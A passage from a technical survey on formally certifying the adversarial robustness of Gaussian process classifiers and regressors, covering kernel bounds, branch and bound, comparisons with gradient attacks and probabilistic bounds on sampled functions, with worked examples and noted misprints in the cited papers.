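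| Matérn, half-integer smoothness | Weighted squared distance | Exponential in √φ times a polynomial in √φ | Yes |
| Periodic | Weighted sum of squared sines of the coordinate differences | Decaying exponential | No |

For the periodic kernel, U maximises each training point's contribution separately. The resulting bound is sound even though the maxima may occur at different inputs.

The verifier can also bound combinations of kernels. For a sum with positive weights, it adds the corresponding lines. For a product, it uses McCormick's inequalities, a standard tool in optimisation, to bound the product by a weighted sum of the two factors, which it can then treat like any other sum. Sums and products together cover the generalised spectral kernels, which combine cosines with decaying functions and can approximate any kernel as closely as desired. However, a proof about the approximation applies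 to the original model only if the verifier also bounds the effect of the difference. Cardelli and colleagues had earlier worked out bounds for the ReLU kernel, which comes from wide neural networks.

### What each step costs

The mean is cheap. It takes one evaluation of U for each output of the model, and with the squared exponential kernel this takes a number of operations proportional to nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. (Patanè and colleagues give n + d, but each coordinate's parabola needs its own sum over the training inputs.)

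Bounding the variance takes far more computation than bounding the mean. The quadratic programme has d + 2n + nd variables, covering the input, the kernel values, the φᵢ and their separate coordinates. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of variables. For each of the 2n + 1 linear programmes used for the lower bound, it grows slightly faster than the 2.5th power of that number.

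| Bound | Problem to solve | Worst-case cost, with V = d + 2n + nd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, lower or upper | One evaluation of U | nd for the squared exponential kernel |
| Variance, upper | One convex quadratic programme | V³ |
| Variance, lower | 2n + 1 linear programmes | V²·⁵ log V for each |

Patanè and colleagues trained their image classifiers on 1,000 images, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. If every pixel could change, V would be 198,196. They kept the problem manageable by letting only a few prominent pixels change. With ten such pixels, V drops to 12,010, and solving the quadratic programme takes about 4,500 times less computation in the worst case. But the certificate then covers only changes to those ten pixels.

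Sparse GPs also reduce the computation by summarising the training data with a smaller set of inducing points. Their mean and variance have the same form, so n becomes the number of inducing points. The experiments used between 100 and 500 inducing points for up to 7,500 training points. As with any approximate posterior, the proof then covers only the sparse model. Regression avoids most of the computation because its robustness property involves only the mean. Patanè and colleagues used this property to analyse a 14-output regression model of water quality.

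### How the bounds tighten as T shrinks

Patanè and colleagues prove that the enclosing lines converge to the kernel as the box shrinks. The bounds on the mean and variance then converge to the true values if U converges to the true maximum of the weighted sum. This holds for every kernel in the table, including the periodic one, because the separate maxima almost coincide on a small enough box.

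The speed of convergence follows from the geometry of chords and tangents. If φ(x, xᵢ) varies over an interval of length w, neither line is ever further from ψ than w²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative of ψ on that interval. Since w shrinks at least in proportion to the width of T once T is small, halving the width should eventually cut the error to about a quarter. In the two-point model, going from a half-width of 0.5 to 0.25 gives these results:

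| Quantity | True value on [0.5, 1.5] | Bound | True value on [0.75, 1.25] | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.7805 | 0.7804 |
| Highest mean | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Lowest variance | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Highest variance | 0.288 | 0.295 | 0.145 | 0.146 |

Three of the bounds improve by a factor of four or more, but the upper bound on the mean gets worse. The tangent under k(x, −1) touches the curve at the midpoint of the range of φ, and in the wider interval this midpoint happened to lie closer to the input with the highest mean. The worsening is temporary, and the error falls to 0.003 at a half-width of 0.1. A bound for a large box also holds for any smaller box inside it, so a verifier who splits T should keep the old bound whenever it is tighter.

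The error also depends on the trained model. The errors in the lines are multiplied by the weights tᵢ, and because every term has to be bounded on the safe side, errors from positive and negative weights add up instead of cancelling. Weights become large when a GP with little observation noise has to fit different labels at nearby inputs. With the kernel of the example, two training inputs 0.1 apart with labels −1 and +1 get weights of about ±200 if there is no noise, and about ±9.5 if the noise variance is 0.1, so the possible error in the mean bound for the same box is 21 times larger in the noiseless model. To compensate, a verifier would need boxes between four and five times narrower along each coordinate. In ten dimensions, that means millions of times as many boxes if they all have to be that small. Branch and bound can avoid much of that work by splitting only the boxes where the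 bounds are still too loose.

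## Certifying the decision of a Gaussian process classifier

A certificate for a classifier concerns its class probabilities, so the verifier has to convert bounds on the latent mean and variance into a range for those probabilities. Blaas and colleagues derived this conversion for two classes with a probit link, and for several classes. Patanè and colleagues added the logistic link. Both methods then tighten the range by branch and bound.

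### Two classes

With a probit link, the class probability at an input with posterior mean μ and variance v is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)). If the mean lies between μ_L and μ_U and the variance between v_L and v_U everywhere in T, then the minimum of this formula over these ranges is a lower bound on the class probability throughout T.

The formula increases with the mean, so the lowest value uses μ_L. The worst variance depends on the sign of μ_L. A larger variance moves the fraction towards zero and the probability towards one half. If μ_L is positive, this lowers the probability, and the worst case is the largest variance. If μ_L is negative, the probability is already below one half and a larger variance would raise it, so the worst case is the smallest variance. Upper bounds work the same way in reverse:

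lowest probability ≥ Φ(μ_L/√(1 + v)), with v = v_U if μ_L ≥ 0 and v = v_L otherwise,

highest probability ≤ Φ(μ_U/√(1 + v)), with v = v_L if μ_U ≥ 0 and v = v_U otherwise.

In the two-point model with γ = 0.5, the mean lies between 0.576 and 0.933 and the variance between 0.025 and 0.295. The lower bound is Φ(0.576/√1.295) = 0.694 and the upper bound is Φ(0.933/√1.025) = 0.822. The true range is 0.698 to 0.809. Nearly three-quarters of the gap between the lower bound and the true minimum arises because the formula combines the lowest mean, at x = 0.5, with the highest variance, at x = 1.5, although no single input has both.

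The logistic link has no closed form for the averaged probability, but Patanè and colleagues prove that its extremes occur at the same corners of the rectangle. Write the latent value as μ + sz, where s is the standard deviation and z is a standard Gaussian variable. The derivative of the averaged probability with respect to s is then

∫₀^∞ z (σ′(μ + sz) − σ′(μ − sz)) N(z) dz,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and N is the standard Gaussian density. The slope is steepest at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides. If μ is positive, μ + sz is further from zero than μ − sz, so the bracket is negative and more uncertainty lowers the probability. If μ is negative, the signs reverse. The verifier therefore needs only one numerical integral for each bound. For the lower bound in the example, the integral is about 0.632. A strict proof would also have to allow for the error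 of the numerical integration.

### When the variance matters

With two classes, a link function that is symmetric about zero and a threshold of one half, the decision depends only on the sign of the posterior mean. Bounds on the mean are therefore enough to check whether the decision can change, although Patanè and colleagues describe considering only the latent mean as a limitation of earlier work by Smith and colleagues (2019). With 1,000 training points, omitting the variance bounds avoids one quadratic programme and 2,001 linear programmes for each box.

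The variance does matter if the threshold is not one half. For example, a spam filter whose owner thinks that losing a real email is nine times as bad as receiving an unwanted one should block only emails with a spam probability above 0.9. In general, the probability exceeds a threshold c when

μ > Φ⁻¹(c) √(1 + v).

If c is above one half, an attacker can make this condition fail by moving the input to a region where the model has little data, even if the mean stays high. Suppose the two-point model must give a probability of at least 0.75 before the system acts. At x = 1.7 the mean is 0.784, but the probability is 0.743, which is below the threshold. If the variance had stayed at its value at x* = 1, the probability would have been 0.774.

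The variance also matters when there are three or more classes, and for some approximations to the posterior. Blaas and colleagues note that their method extends to posteriors that are mixtures of Gaussians. The class probability is then a weighted average of one Φ term per component. If the component means have different signs, whether this average exceeds one half can depend on the variances.

Even then, an easily computed variance bound may be good enough. The posterior variance lies between 0 and the prior variance, which is 1 in the example. Setting v = 1 gives a lower bound of Φ(0.576/√2) = 0.658 at γ = 0.5, which certifies a threshold of 0.65 without solving any optimisation problem for the variance.

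### More than two classes

With m classes, each input has m latent values, and the probability of class i is the average of the softmax over their joint Gaussian distribution. This average has no closed form, so Blaas and colleagues bound it by dividing the space of latent values into boxes. In each box, the softmax probability of class i is lowest at the corner where the latent value of i is lowest and all the others are highest. The verifier multiplies that corner value by the lowest probability, over all inputs in T, that the latent values fall in the box. The sum of these products over all boxes is a sound lower bound. Using the opposite corners and the highest box probabilities gives an upper bound.

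The method also bounds the box probabilities, one latent value at a time. It bounds the probability that the last value falls in its interval, then the probability that the previous one does given any permitted value of the last, and so on, and multiplies these bounds. Each factor involves a single Gaussian variable whose mean and variance lie in known ranges. The probability that this variable falls in its interval is lowest when the mean is as far as possible from the interval's midpoint and the variance is at one end of its range. It is highest when the mean is as close as possible to the midpoint and the variance is the smallest allowed, though if the mean is outside the interval, an intermediate variance may give the highest probability.

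This step contains another misprint. In the paper by Blaas and colleagues and the 2021 preprint by Patanè and colleagues, the formula for the conditional mean of one latent value given the others has a minus sign where the standard formula for Gaussian variables has a plus. The error has no effect if the latent values are independent, but otherwise it can make the bounds invalid.

The discretised bound can be very loose on a large T. In the two-class example with γ = 0.5, the closed form gives 0.694, but the discretised lower bound is only 0.43 when the latent line is cut once, at zero. The bound falls to 0.23 with four intervals of equal probability under the link, and approaches 0.16 as the number of intervals grows. More intervals make it worse because the method chooses the worst mean and variance separately for each one. Finer cuts of the latent line help only after T has been divided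 into boxes so small that the mean and variance hardly vary within them.

Once the verifier has a range for every class's probability, the decision is safe if the lower bound for the chosen class is above the upper bound for each of the others. A decision can also be safe without passing this test. If the chosen class's probability varies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the next most likely class's is always 0.1 lower, the decision never changes, but the second class's maximum of 0.5 is above the chosen class's minimum of 0.4. Blaas and colleagues suggest bounding the difference between the two probabilities directly, which avoids this problem. They also mention training a two-class model for each class against the rest. The simple bounds above apply to each of those models, but the result is a different classifier.

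### Branch and bound

If the first bounds are too loose, the verifier can split T and bound each part. The algorithm below finds the lowest class probability to within a tolerance ε, and the highest can be found in the same way.

1. Start with a list that contains only T.
2. Take from the list the box with the lowest lower bound.
3. Bound the mean and variance in this box and convert them into a lower bound on the class probability.
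4. Evaluate the classifier at one or more points in the box. The lowest value found anywhere so far is an upper bound on the true minimum.
5. If the gap between the box's two bounds is more than ε, cut the box in half along one coordinate and put both halves on the list.
6. Take the lowest of the boxes' lower bounds as the lower bound for T. Stop when it is within ε of the upper bound, and otherwise return to step 2.

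The choice of points in step 4 affects the speed. Patanè and colleagues use the four inputs that solve the bounding problems for the mean and variance, since these are likely to be close to the extremes. If the probability at x* is above one half, any point with a probability below one half is an adversarial example, so the search for a proof can also produce a counterexample.

As published, step 6 sets the lower bound for T to the smallest lower bound among the boxes still on the list, but step 2 has already removed any box that step 5 doesn't split. An implementation that followed this literally could drop the box containing the true minimum and report a bound that is too high. The comparison must therefore include the lower bounds of boxes removed without being split.

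Two conditions guarantee that the algorithm finishes. The first is consistency, which means that in every box the lower bound is no higher than the true minimum and the upper bound is no lower. The second is uniform convergence, which means that for any ε there is a size r such that the two bounds are within ε of each other in every box with a diameter below r. T can be divided into finitely many boxes of that size, so the algorithm needs only finitely many splits, as long as its splitting rule eventually shrinks every side. Patanè and colleagues choose the coordinate to split at random, which shrinks every side with probability one. Always splitting the longest side also shrinks every side, without relying on chance.

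The first condition holds by construction. For the second, Patanè and colleagues prove that the bounds on the class probability converge whenever the bounds on the mean and variance do. In the two-class proof, they divide the latent line into about 2/ε intervals, which introduces an error of at most ε/2. Small enough boxes keep the remaining error below ε/2.

The algorithm can also be stopped at any time, because every lower bound it computes is sound. If time runs out before the bound for T rises above one half, the range is still valid but too wide to settle the question.

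### A case the first pass cannot decide

With γ = 0.99, T runs from 0.01 to 1.99 and the two-point model is only just robust. The true minimum of the posterior mean is 0.0126, at x = 0.01, but the first lower bound is −0.0099, which does not prove that the model is robust. The decision depends only on the sign of the mean, so the table leaves out the variance.

| Box | Lower bound on the mean | True minimum | Result |
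|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1.99 | −0.0099 | 0.0126 | Split at 1 |
| 1 to 1.99 | 0.601 | 0.623 | Certified |
| 0.01 to 1 | −0.0099 | 0.0126 | Split at 0.505 |
| 0.505 to 1 | 0.581 | 0.583 | Certified |
| 0.01 to 0.505 | 0.0004 | 0.0126 | Certified |

The first split doesn't improve the bound near x = 0.01. The lower line for k(x, 1) depends on the range of squared distances from the training input +1, and that range is the same on the left half as on the whole of T. The second split removes the short distances, so the tangent fits better at the far end, and the bound rises just above zero. A third split, at 0.2575, would raise it to 0.0087.

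This example also shows that stopping at a fixed tolerance can be a mistake. Patanè and colleagues use ε = 0.01 in most of their experiments. If we take zero as the lower bound on the variance, the first pass gives a lower bound of 0.496 on the class probability, and the probability at x = 0.01 is 0.504. The gap of 0.008 is below the tolerance, so the algorithm would stop immediately with a range that includes one half. A verifier who wants a decision should continue until the lower bound is above one half or the probability at some evaluated point is below one half.

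Without a tolerance, however, the algorithm may never stop. At γ = 1, the class probability reaches its minimum of exactly one half at x = 0, so no evaluated point falls below one half, and the lower bound approaches that value without exceeding it. Practical versions therefore need a time limit or a very small tolerance, and they report the question as undecided when they reach it. At γ = 1.1, the algorithm would stop at the first point it evaluates, x = −0.1, because the mean there is negative.

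### What the search costs

In the worst case, the search takes time exponential in the number of input coordinates the attacker can change. Halving every side of a box once produces 1,024 boxes in ten dimensions, and halving them again produces more than a million. With m > 2 classes, the method also has to divide the latent space into about 1/εᵐ boxes. At ε = 0.01, that is a million boxes for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten.

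Blaas and colleagues measured running times on a laptop for a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, averaging over 50 test images. They scaled the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and used a tolerance of 0.025. With γ = 0.25, the average time was under 5 seconds when only a few pixels could change, but rose to almost 250 seconds beyond seven pixels. With γ = 0.125, the average was still only a few seconds for ten pixels. The tolerance had less effect on running time, and with five pixels, γ = 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.01, the average was below 2 seconds.

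The difference between the two values of γ suggests that the exponential worst case is a poor guide to small perturbations, where the first few boxes may be enough. But even ten of the 196 pixels in these images are only about 5%, so the measurements don't show that the method could certify a model against small changes to every pixel.

### How the method compares with an attack

Patanè and colleagues tested two-class models on four datasets, using a squared exponential kernel throughout. They used 1,000 training points for each of three datasets and do not state the training size for the fourth.

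| Dataset | Task | What the attacker can change | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | Separate two clouds of points in the plane | Both coordinates | About 98% |
| SPAM | Separate spam from other email | All 11 features used | About 93% |
| MNIST38 | Separate handwritten 3s from 8s, at 14 by 14 pixels | Selected pixels | About 98% |
| F-MNIST-TS | Separate T-shirts from shirts, at 14 by 14 pixels | Selected pixels | About 90% |

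For the images, SIFT, a standard algorithm for finding distinctive patches, selected the pixels.

In the first experiment, they took one test point from each dataset, increased γ step by step and compared the computed prediction range with the result of GPFGS, the gradient attack from *How Wrong Am I?*. Branch and bound found adversarial examples for all four points. GPFGS found none for the Synthetic2D and MNIST38 points. For the F-MNIST-TS point, it changed the decision but underestimated how far the probability could move. It did well only on SPAM, where the model is almost linear around the point. Blaas and colleagues had already tried the attack on two MNIST38 images, and it failed on both, even with γ = 1, which lets the selected pixels take any value.

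GPFGS fails because it relies on a linear approximation to the model. At the Synthetic2D point, the gradient points away from the decision boundary, so no value of γ reaches the other class. An attack that took many small steps from several random starting points might well have succeeded, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also used too few points to measure how often gradient attacks miss adversarial examples. But it shows that a failed attack can wrongly suggest that a point is safe, even with two input dimensions, where a grid of test points would have found the adversarial example.

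### Laplace, expectation propagation and sparse models

The second experiment compared ways of approximating the posterior. For 50 random test points from each dataset, Patanè and colleagues computed

δ = upper bound on the highest class probability − lower bound on the lowest

for γ = 0.1, and called a model more robust if δ was smaller. Models trained with expectation propagation (EP) were consistently more robust than those trained with the Laplace approximation. On Synthetic2D and MNIST38 they were about five times more robust, and the difference was smallest on SPAM. More rounds of hyperparameter training, from 10 up to 100, also reduced δ.

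Blaas and colleagues checked whether the more robust models also had more accurate posteriors. They measured how far each approximation was from a reference posterior computed with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method.

| Dataset | Laplace's distance from the reference | EP's distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MNIST38 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

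EP is closer on all three datasets, and the two methods are most alike on SPAM, where their robustness also differs least. Both papers conclude that more accurate inference makes a GP more robust. Three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the differences in accuracy and robustness don't match well in size. On MNIST38, a modest difference in accuracy accompanies a fivefold difference in δ. The comparison probably also mixes two effects, because each method trains the kernel's hyperparameters with its own approximation. The resulting models may therefore differ in their kernels as well as their posteriors.

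A small δ is also different from a robust decision. Label regression and the Laplace approximation give the two-point model the same decision at every input, so both are robust for the same values of γ. But at γ = 0.5, the true prediction range has a width of 0.11 under label regression and 0.05 under Laplace. The Laplace model is about twice as robust by the δ measure, only because its probabilities are all closer to one half. The experimental δ values therefore don't measure how many decisions an attacker could change, although this effect doesn't explain why Laplace had the larger δ in those experiments.

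A third experiment covered sparse GPs trained on 250 to 7,500 images, again with 50 test points, but with EP throughout and γ = 0.15. Patanè and colleagues compared three sparse approximations, FIC, DTC and VAR. With FIC and VAR, more training images generally meant a smaller δ, although VAR became numerically unstable above 2,500 images and lost some robustness when stabilised. With DTC, δ got slightly worse on MNIST38 and stayed about the same on F-MNIST-TS. The number of inducing points, which determines how much computation the bounds require, had little effect.

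### Using the ranges to explain a decision

The same ranges can show which inputs matter most to a prediction. Patanè and colleagues let one coordinate rise by up to γ, then fall by up to γ, and score it by comparing the highest and lowest class probabilities in the two cases. The score is negative if raising the coordinate lowers the probabilities.

They compared the score with LIME, a widely used tool that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input. In averages over 50 Synthetic2D test points, LIME got the direction of both coordinates wrong. The new score made the same mistake when γ was small but got both right at γ = 2, because the wider interval reached the part of the plane where the probability changes.

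They ranked the pixels in six images by importance using each method, then changed them in that order. The images came from three-class versions of the two image datasets. In some cases, LIME's ordering required changing more than three times as many pixels as theirs to reach an adversarial example. The successful changes to digits made visual sense, such as giving a 3 the upper half of an 8. For the clothing images, changing pixels near the border was enough, which suggests that the model relied on details with no obvious connection to the garment.

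### Larger models

A more recent paper, *Global optimization of Gaussian processes* (Schweidtmann and colleagues, 2020), speeds up optimization of the posterior mean. It uses branch and bound with McCormick relaxations, which build bounds for a complicated formula from bounds for its parts. The method comes from engineering design and was tested on regression models, but it also applies to two-class decisions because they depend only on the sign of the mean. The paper also derives relaxations for several quantities that combine the mean and variance, including the probability that a new design improves on the best so far. That probability has nearly the same form as the probit class probability, so the technique could perhaps be adapted to prediction ranges.

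Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026) found in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization of Gaussian Process* that such relaxations scale poorly as the number of training points grows. Their method, PALM-Mean, uses tighter bounds for the training points that matter in the current box. If a point's term in the posterior mean can reach 0.01 in absolute value somewhere in the box, PALM-Mean encloses its kernel curve with several short line segments, whereas the method of Patanè and colleagues uses one line on each side. For other points, PALM-Mean uses constant bounds based on their nearest and furthest distances to the box. The tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes, but each box requires solving a harder optimisation problem that includes whole-number variables.

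On a two-dimensional test function with up to 1,500 training points, PALM-Mean solved every problem within ten minutes on one processor core. The success rate of SCIP, the best of three general-purpose solvers, fell sharply at 1,500 points. In six dimensions, PALM-Mean with 16 cores solved nearly all problems with up to 500 training points. On a four-dimensional chemical reaction model with 78 training points, it needed 110 boxes and 33.5 seconds on one core, compared with 66,222 boxes and 106.9 seconds for SCIP. On a harder model of 3D printing, PALM-Mean with 16 cores was fastest, at about 18 minutes. On one core, it ran out of time after an hour, while SCIP finished in 29 minutes on one core.

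Tang and colleagues search the whole range of possible designs for the lowest mean. A verifier's task is easier in one respect, because it searches only a small box around one input and can stop as soon as the sign is settled. But even a small image has far more input dimensions than their largest problems, which have ten. They didn't compare PALM-Mean with the algorithm of Patanè and colleagues, so how much it would speed up a certificate is unknown. They also leave the variance to future work, because it involves a sum over pairs of training points. For a decision that depends on the variance, PALM-Mean could therefore bound only the mean, and the verifier would need a separate method for the variance.

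## Bounding the probability that a sampled function changes its output

A system that runs one function drawn from the posterior needs a bound on φ₁, the probability that this function drops by more than δ somewhere in T. Write the drop from the test point to x as

h(x) = f(x*) − f(x).

Then φ₁ is the probability that the supremum of h over T, its largest value there, exceeds δ.

T contains infinitely many points, so summing a failure probability over them gives a useless bound. Brownian motion, a random path with independent steps, is one of the few GPs whose supremum has a known distribution. Once the path reaches a level u, it is equally likely to finish above or below u, so the chance that it ever reaches u is twice the chance that it finishes above u. *Sharp Bounds for Near-Maximizers of Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses this reflection principle to show that a path extending in both directions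 from zero, over times from −L to L, has an expected supremum of exactly 2√(L/π). The argument depends on independent steps, which a GP with a smooth kernel doesn't have, so Cardelli and colleagues compute an upper bound on φ₁ instead.

### Deriving the bound

Differences of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so under the posterior h is itself a GP. Its mean at x is μ(x*) − μ(x). Subtracting that mean leaves a GP with mean zero, which we can call g:

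h(x) = μ(x*) − μ(x) + g(x).

The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values. If M is the largest drop in the posterior mean over T, then

φ₁ ≤ P(sup g > δ − M).

The proof sketch in the main text of the paper reverses the sign of the difference and works with f(x) − f(x*), although the full proof in the supplement has the correct sign. The reversal does not affect g, which is symmetric about zero, but it would replace the largest drop in the mean with the largest rise. In the two-point model with γ = 0.2, the largest drop is 0.085 and the largest rise is only about 0.028.

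The next step bounds the expected value of sup g, using Dudley's entropy integral. Define the distance between two inputs as the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′) under the posterior, and let N(z) be the number of balls of radius z, in this distance, needed to cover T. Dudley's result is

E[sup g] ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz,

with z running from zero upwards. The reason is that the largest of N Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation s has an expected value of at most s√(2 ln N), whether or not they are independent. The proof approximates T by a coarse set of points, then by finer and finer ones. Each refinement involves more corrections than the last, but the corrections are smaller, and the integral adds up their expected maxima.

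The Borell–TIS inequality then limits how far sup g can rise above its expected value. If ξ is the largest variance of g in T, then for any r > 0

P(sup g > E[sup g] + r) ≤ exp(−r²/(2ξ)).

The number of points in T doesn't appear. To see why, take finitely many points and write each value of g as a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian variables. The squared weights for each value add up to its variance, which is at most ξ. Moving the vector of independent variables by a distance s therefore changes every value of g, and so the largest one, by at most s√ξ. A function of independent Gaussians that changes this slowly stays close to its expected value. (The paper prints the inequality without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the bound larger than one.)

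### Theorem 1 and its constants

Putting the steps together gives Theorem 1 of Cardelli and colleagues. Let T be a box in d dimensions with sides of length D = 2γ, and let K be a constant such that the distance between any two inputs in T is at most K times their ordinary Euclidean distance. Define the entropy term

J = 12 ∫₀ᴿ √(d ln(1 + √d·K·D/z)) dz,

where R is half the largest distance between two points of T. If η = δ − M − J is positive, then

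φ₁ ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ)).

If η is zero or negative, the theorem gives no bound.

The table shows where a verifier gets each constant, with values for the two-point model at γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.5.

| Constant | Meaning | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Largest drop in the posterior mean | μ(x*) minus a lower bound on the mean over T | 0.006 |
| ξ | Largest posterior variance of the drop | A convex quadratic programme like the one for the variance, with an extra variable for k(x, x*) | 0.00037 |
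| K | Ratio of the two distances | From the kernel alone | 1 |
| R | Where the integral stops | √ξ, or K√d·D/2 | 0.02 |
| J | Entropy term | The integral above | 0.325 |
| η | Slack | δ − M − J | 0.169 |

The resulting bound on φ₁ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The verifier can take K from the prior because conditioning on data never increases the variance of the difference between two function values. For the example kernel, the prior variance of this difference is 2 − 2exp(−r²/2) when the inputs are a distance r apart. This is at most r², so K = 1 works.

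The integral's upper limit, R, depends on the largest distance between two points of T. That distance is at most twice the largest distance from x*, which is √ξ, so the correct bound is 2√ξ. The supplement prints 2ξ, which is too small whenever ξ is below one. At γ = 0.01, setting R to half the printed value makes J about 0.003, while the true expected supremum of g is about 0.008, so J is no longer an upper bound. The paper also defines R inconsistently, as half the largest distance in the theorem and the whole of it in the supplement. Stopping at R = √ξ is safe because a single ball of that radius around x* covers T, so the logarithm of the number of balls needed is zero from there on.

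Another error makes the bound looser, though still sound. The proof counts balls of diameter z, but Dudley's integral uses balls of radius z. Counting by radius would replace D with D/2 inside the logarithm and reduce J by about 16% when R = K√d·D/2.

Theorem 2 covers probabilistic invariance for a model with n outputs, measuring change by the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. If that sum exceeds some level, at least one output must change by more than 1/n of that level. The theorem therefore subtracts the largest change in the mean from δ, divides the remainder equally among the outputs, applies the argument above to each, and adds the results. It doubles the total because a rise now counts as well as a drop. The division weakens the bound considerably. With ten outputs that each behave like the one in the example, and δ still 0.5, the bound would stop working at γ = 0.003.

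### How loose the bound is

If the verifier takes the largest distance as K√d·D, the integral simplifies to

J ≈ 8.1·d·K·D.

In the two-point model this is 16.2γ, which alone reaches δ = 0.5 when γ = 0.031. The next table compares the bound with the true probability.

| γ | J | Bound on φ₁ | True φ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 10⁻²⁶¹ | Below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | About 10⁻¹⁴⁴ |
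| 0.025 | 0.41 | 0.002 | About 10⁻⁹² |
| 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.99 | About 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | None | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 3.25 | None | 0.017 |

Between γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.03, the bound rises from near zero to a value too large to be useful, while the true probability stays very small until γ is several times larger. At γ = 0.025, the verifier can still show that at least 90% of drawn functions are positive on all of T, since f(x*) is below 0.5 with probability 0.094. For comparison, branch and bound certified the same model's averaged decision at γ = 0.99.

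Most of the loss comes from Dudley's integral. On a small interval, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so the expected supremum of g is close to γ times the average absolute slope, or 0.77γ. The entropy term is 21 times larger. This ratio doesn't get much worse with more dimensions, because the true expected supremum also grows in proportion to d. It is about 0.4·d·K·D if the slopes in d directions are independent with standard deviation K. But the permitted γ still shrinks as d grows, and with ten input coordinates, K = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound requires γ below about 0.003.

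Dudley's bound is also loose beyond smooth functions on small boxes. For Brownian motion over times from −1 to 1, the expected supremum is 1.13, but Dudley's integral with the constant 12 gives a bound of at least 15.

Splitting T tightens the bound, since J is proportional to the width of the box. At γ = 0.1, a verifier can cut the interval into 20 pieces of width 0.01, bound the probability of a large drop from x* into each piece, and add the results. The total is about 0.0004, whereas applying the theorem to the whole interval gives no useful bound. In ten dimensions, cutting each side into 20 pieces would produce about 10¹³ boxes.

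### The regression experiment

Cardelli and colleagues tested both theorems on a regression problem with two inputs. They drew 128 training inputs at random, labelled them with a noisy quadratic polynomial, and trained a GP with a squared exponential kernel. They compared two test points, using boxes with γ = 0.1 and values of δ up to 0.2. At the origin, the posterior mean has a saddle point and the variance is nearly flat, so sampled functions should change little. At (3, 3), the mean changes quickly and the variance is high.

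The bounds on φ₁ and φ₂ were always higher at (3, 3) than at the origin, and the bound for safety was always below the one for invariance. To estimate the probabilities from below, the researchers sampled 10,000 functions on a grid of 2,025 points around each test point and counted those that changed by more than δ. The bounds were closer to these estimates at the origin than at (3, 3). The researchers attribute the difference to the higher variance at (3, 3), which loosens both the bound and the estimates of its constants.

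A useful bound at γ = 0.1 may seem surprising after the last table. With the simplified entropy term, J would be 3.2K for this box, and η could be positive at δ = 0.2 only if K were below about 0.06. The result depends on the choice of R. When the data determine the function well, √ξ is much smaller than K√d·D/2, and stopping the integral there makes J much smaller. If K were 1, for example, the bound would start to work at δ = 0.2 once the standard deviation of the drop was below about 0.005. The two-point model has too little data to benefit. (The published curves would be too low if the code behind them used the misprinted 2ξ.)

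The sampled estimates can't replace the bound, because a function can drop by more than δ between grid points. The largest drop on a grid is never more than the largest drop on T. The difference is tiny for smooth functions on a fine grid, but not for rough ones. For example, a Brownian path exceeds 2 between times 0 and 1 with probability 0.046, but the probability that it exceeds 2 at any of 45 evenly spaced points is only about 0.037. The grid in this experiment has 45 points along each side.

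The sampled estimate also has sampling error. If none of 10,000 functions fails, the failure rate on the grid is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, which is too loose to confirm a target of one in a million. The grid also soon becomes too large, since 45 points per coordinate in ten dimensions makes 3 × 10¹⁶ points. Cardelli and colleagues call sampling infeasible for the image classifiers in the same paper. The comparison can still expose a mistake, because an upper bound clearly below the sampled estimate must be wrong.

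### Replacing Dudley's integral with sampling

Later researchers have mostly kept the Borell–TIS inequality and estimated the centre of the distribution by sampling. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, wanted to choose experiments on machines without exceeding a safety limit along the way. They use a sharper form of the inequality, with the median m of the supremum in place of its expected value:

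P(sup g > m + r) ≤ 1 − Φ(r/√ξ).

They also avoid the loss from separating the mean. They divide the random part at each point by the margin that the mean leaves there, instead of subtracting the mean's largest value, and check whether the ratio reaches one. For a drop of δ, the ratio is g(x)/(δ − μ(x*) + μ(x)).

In the two-point model at γ = 0.2, this method gives an upper bound of 0.055 on φ₁, whose true value is 0.017. The original form of the inequality would give about 0.4, even with the exact expected supremum. In a one-dimensional test with 21 training points and a path of 50 points, Tebbe and colleagues found that the median bound was very close to an estimate from a million samples.

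Estimating a median takes far fewer samples than estimating the probability of a rare event, because half the samples lie on each side of the median. Tebbe and colleagues start with 100 samples and double the number until a confidence interval is conclusive. On a model of a fuel injection system, with a permitted failure probability of 0.001 per path, their method completed about 134 experiments in the time ordinary sampling took to complete 12 or 13.

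However, those runs collected an average of 10.8 unsafe measurements, more than such a strict limit would suggest. The GP was probably an inaccurate model of the system, and no bound on the supremum can correct for that. The sampled median also comes from a finite set of points, so it can be lower than the median over the continuous path. The resulting guarantee is statistical and covers only the chosen points. Extending it to all of T would require bounding the function's values between them.

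*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice. It constructs a set of states from which a controlled system with unknown dynamics can stay safe. A GP models the dynamics, and the method puts an ellipsoid of β posterior standard deviations around the GP's prediction at every state and control input. The safe set is valid if the true dynamics lie in every ellipsoid at once, so β has to exceed the supremum of the normalised prediction error with the required probability.

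β can be set either by the Borell–TIS inequality or by sampling functions from the posterior, finding the largest normalised error of each on a grid, and taking the appropriate quantile of these errors. Oh and colleagues tested both methods on dynamics drawn from the GP itself, so the model was correct by construction.

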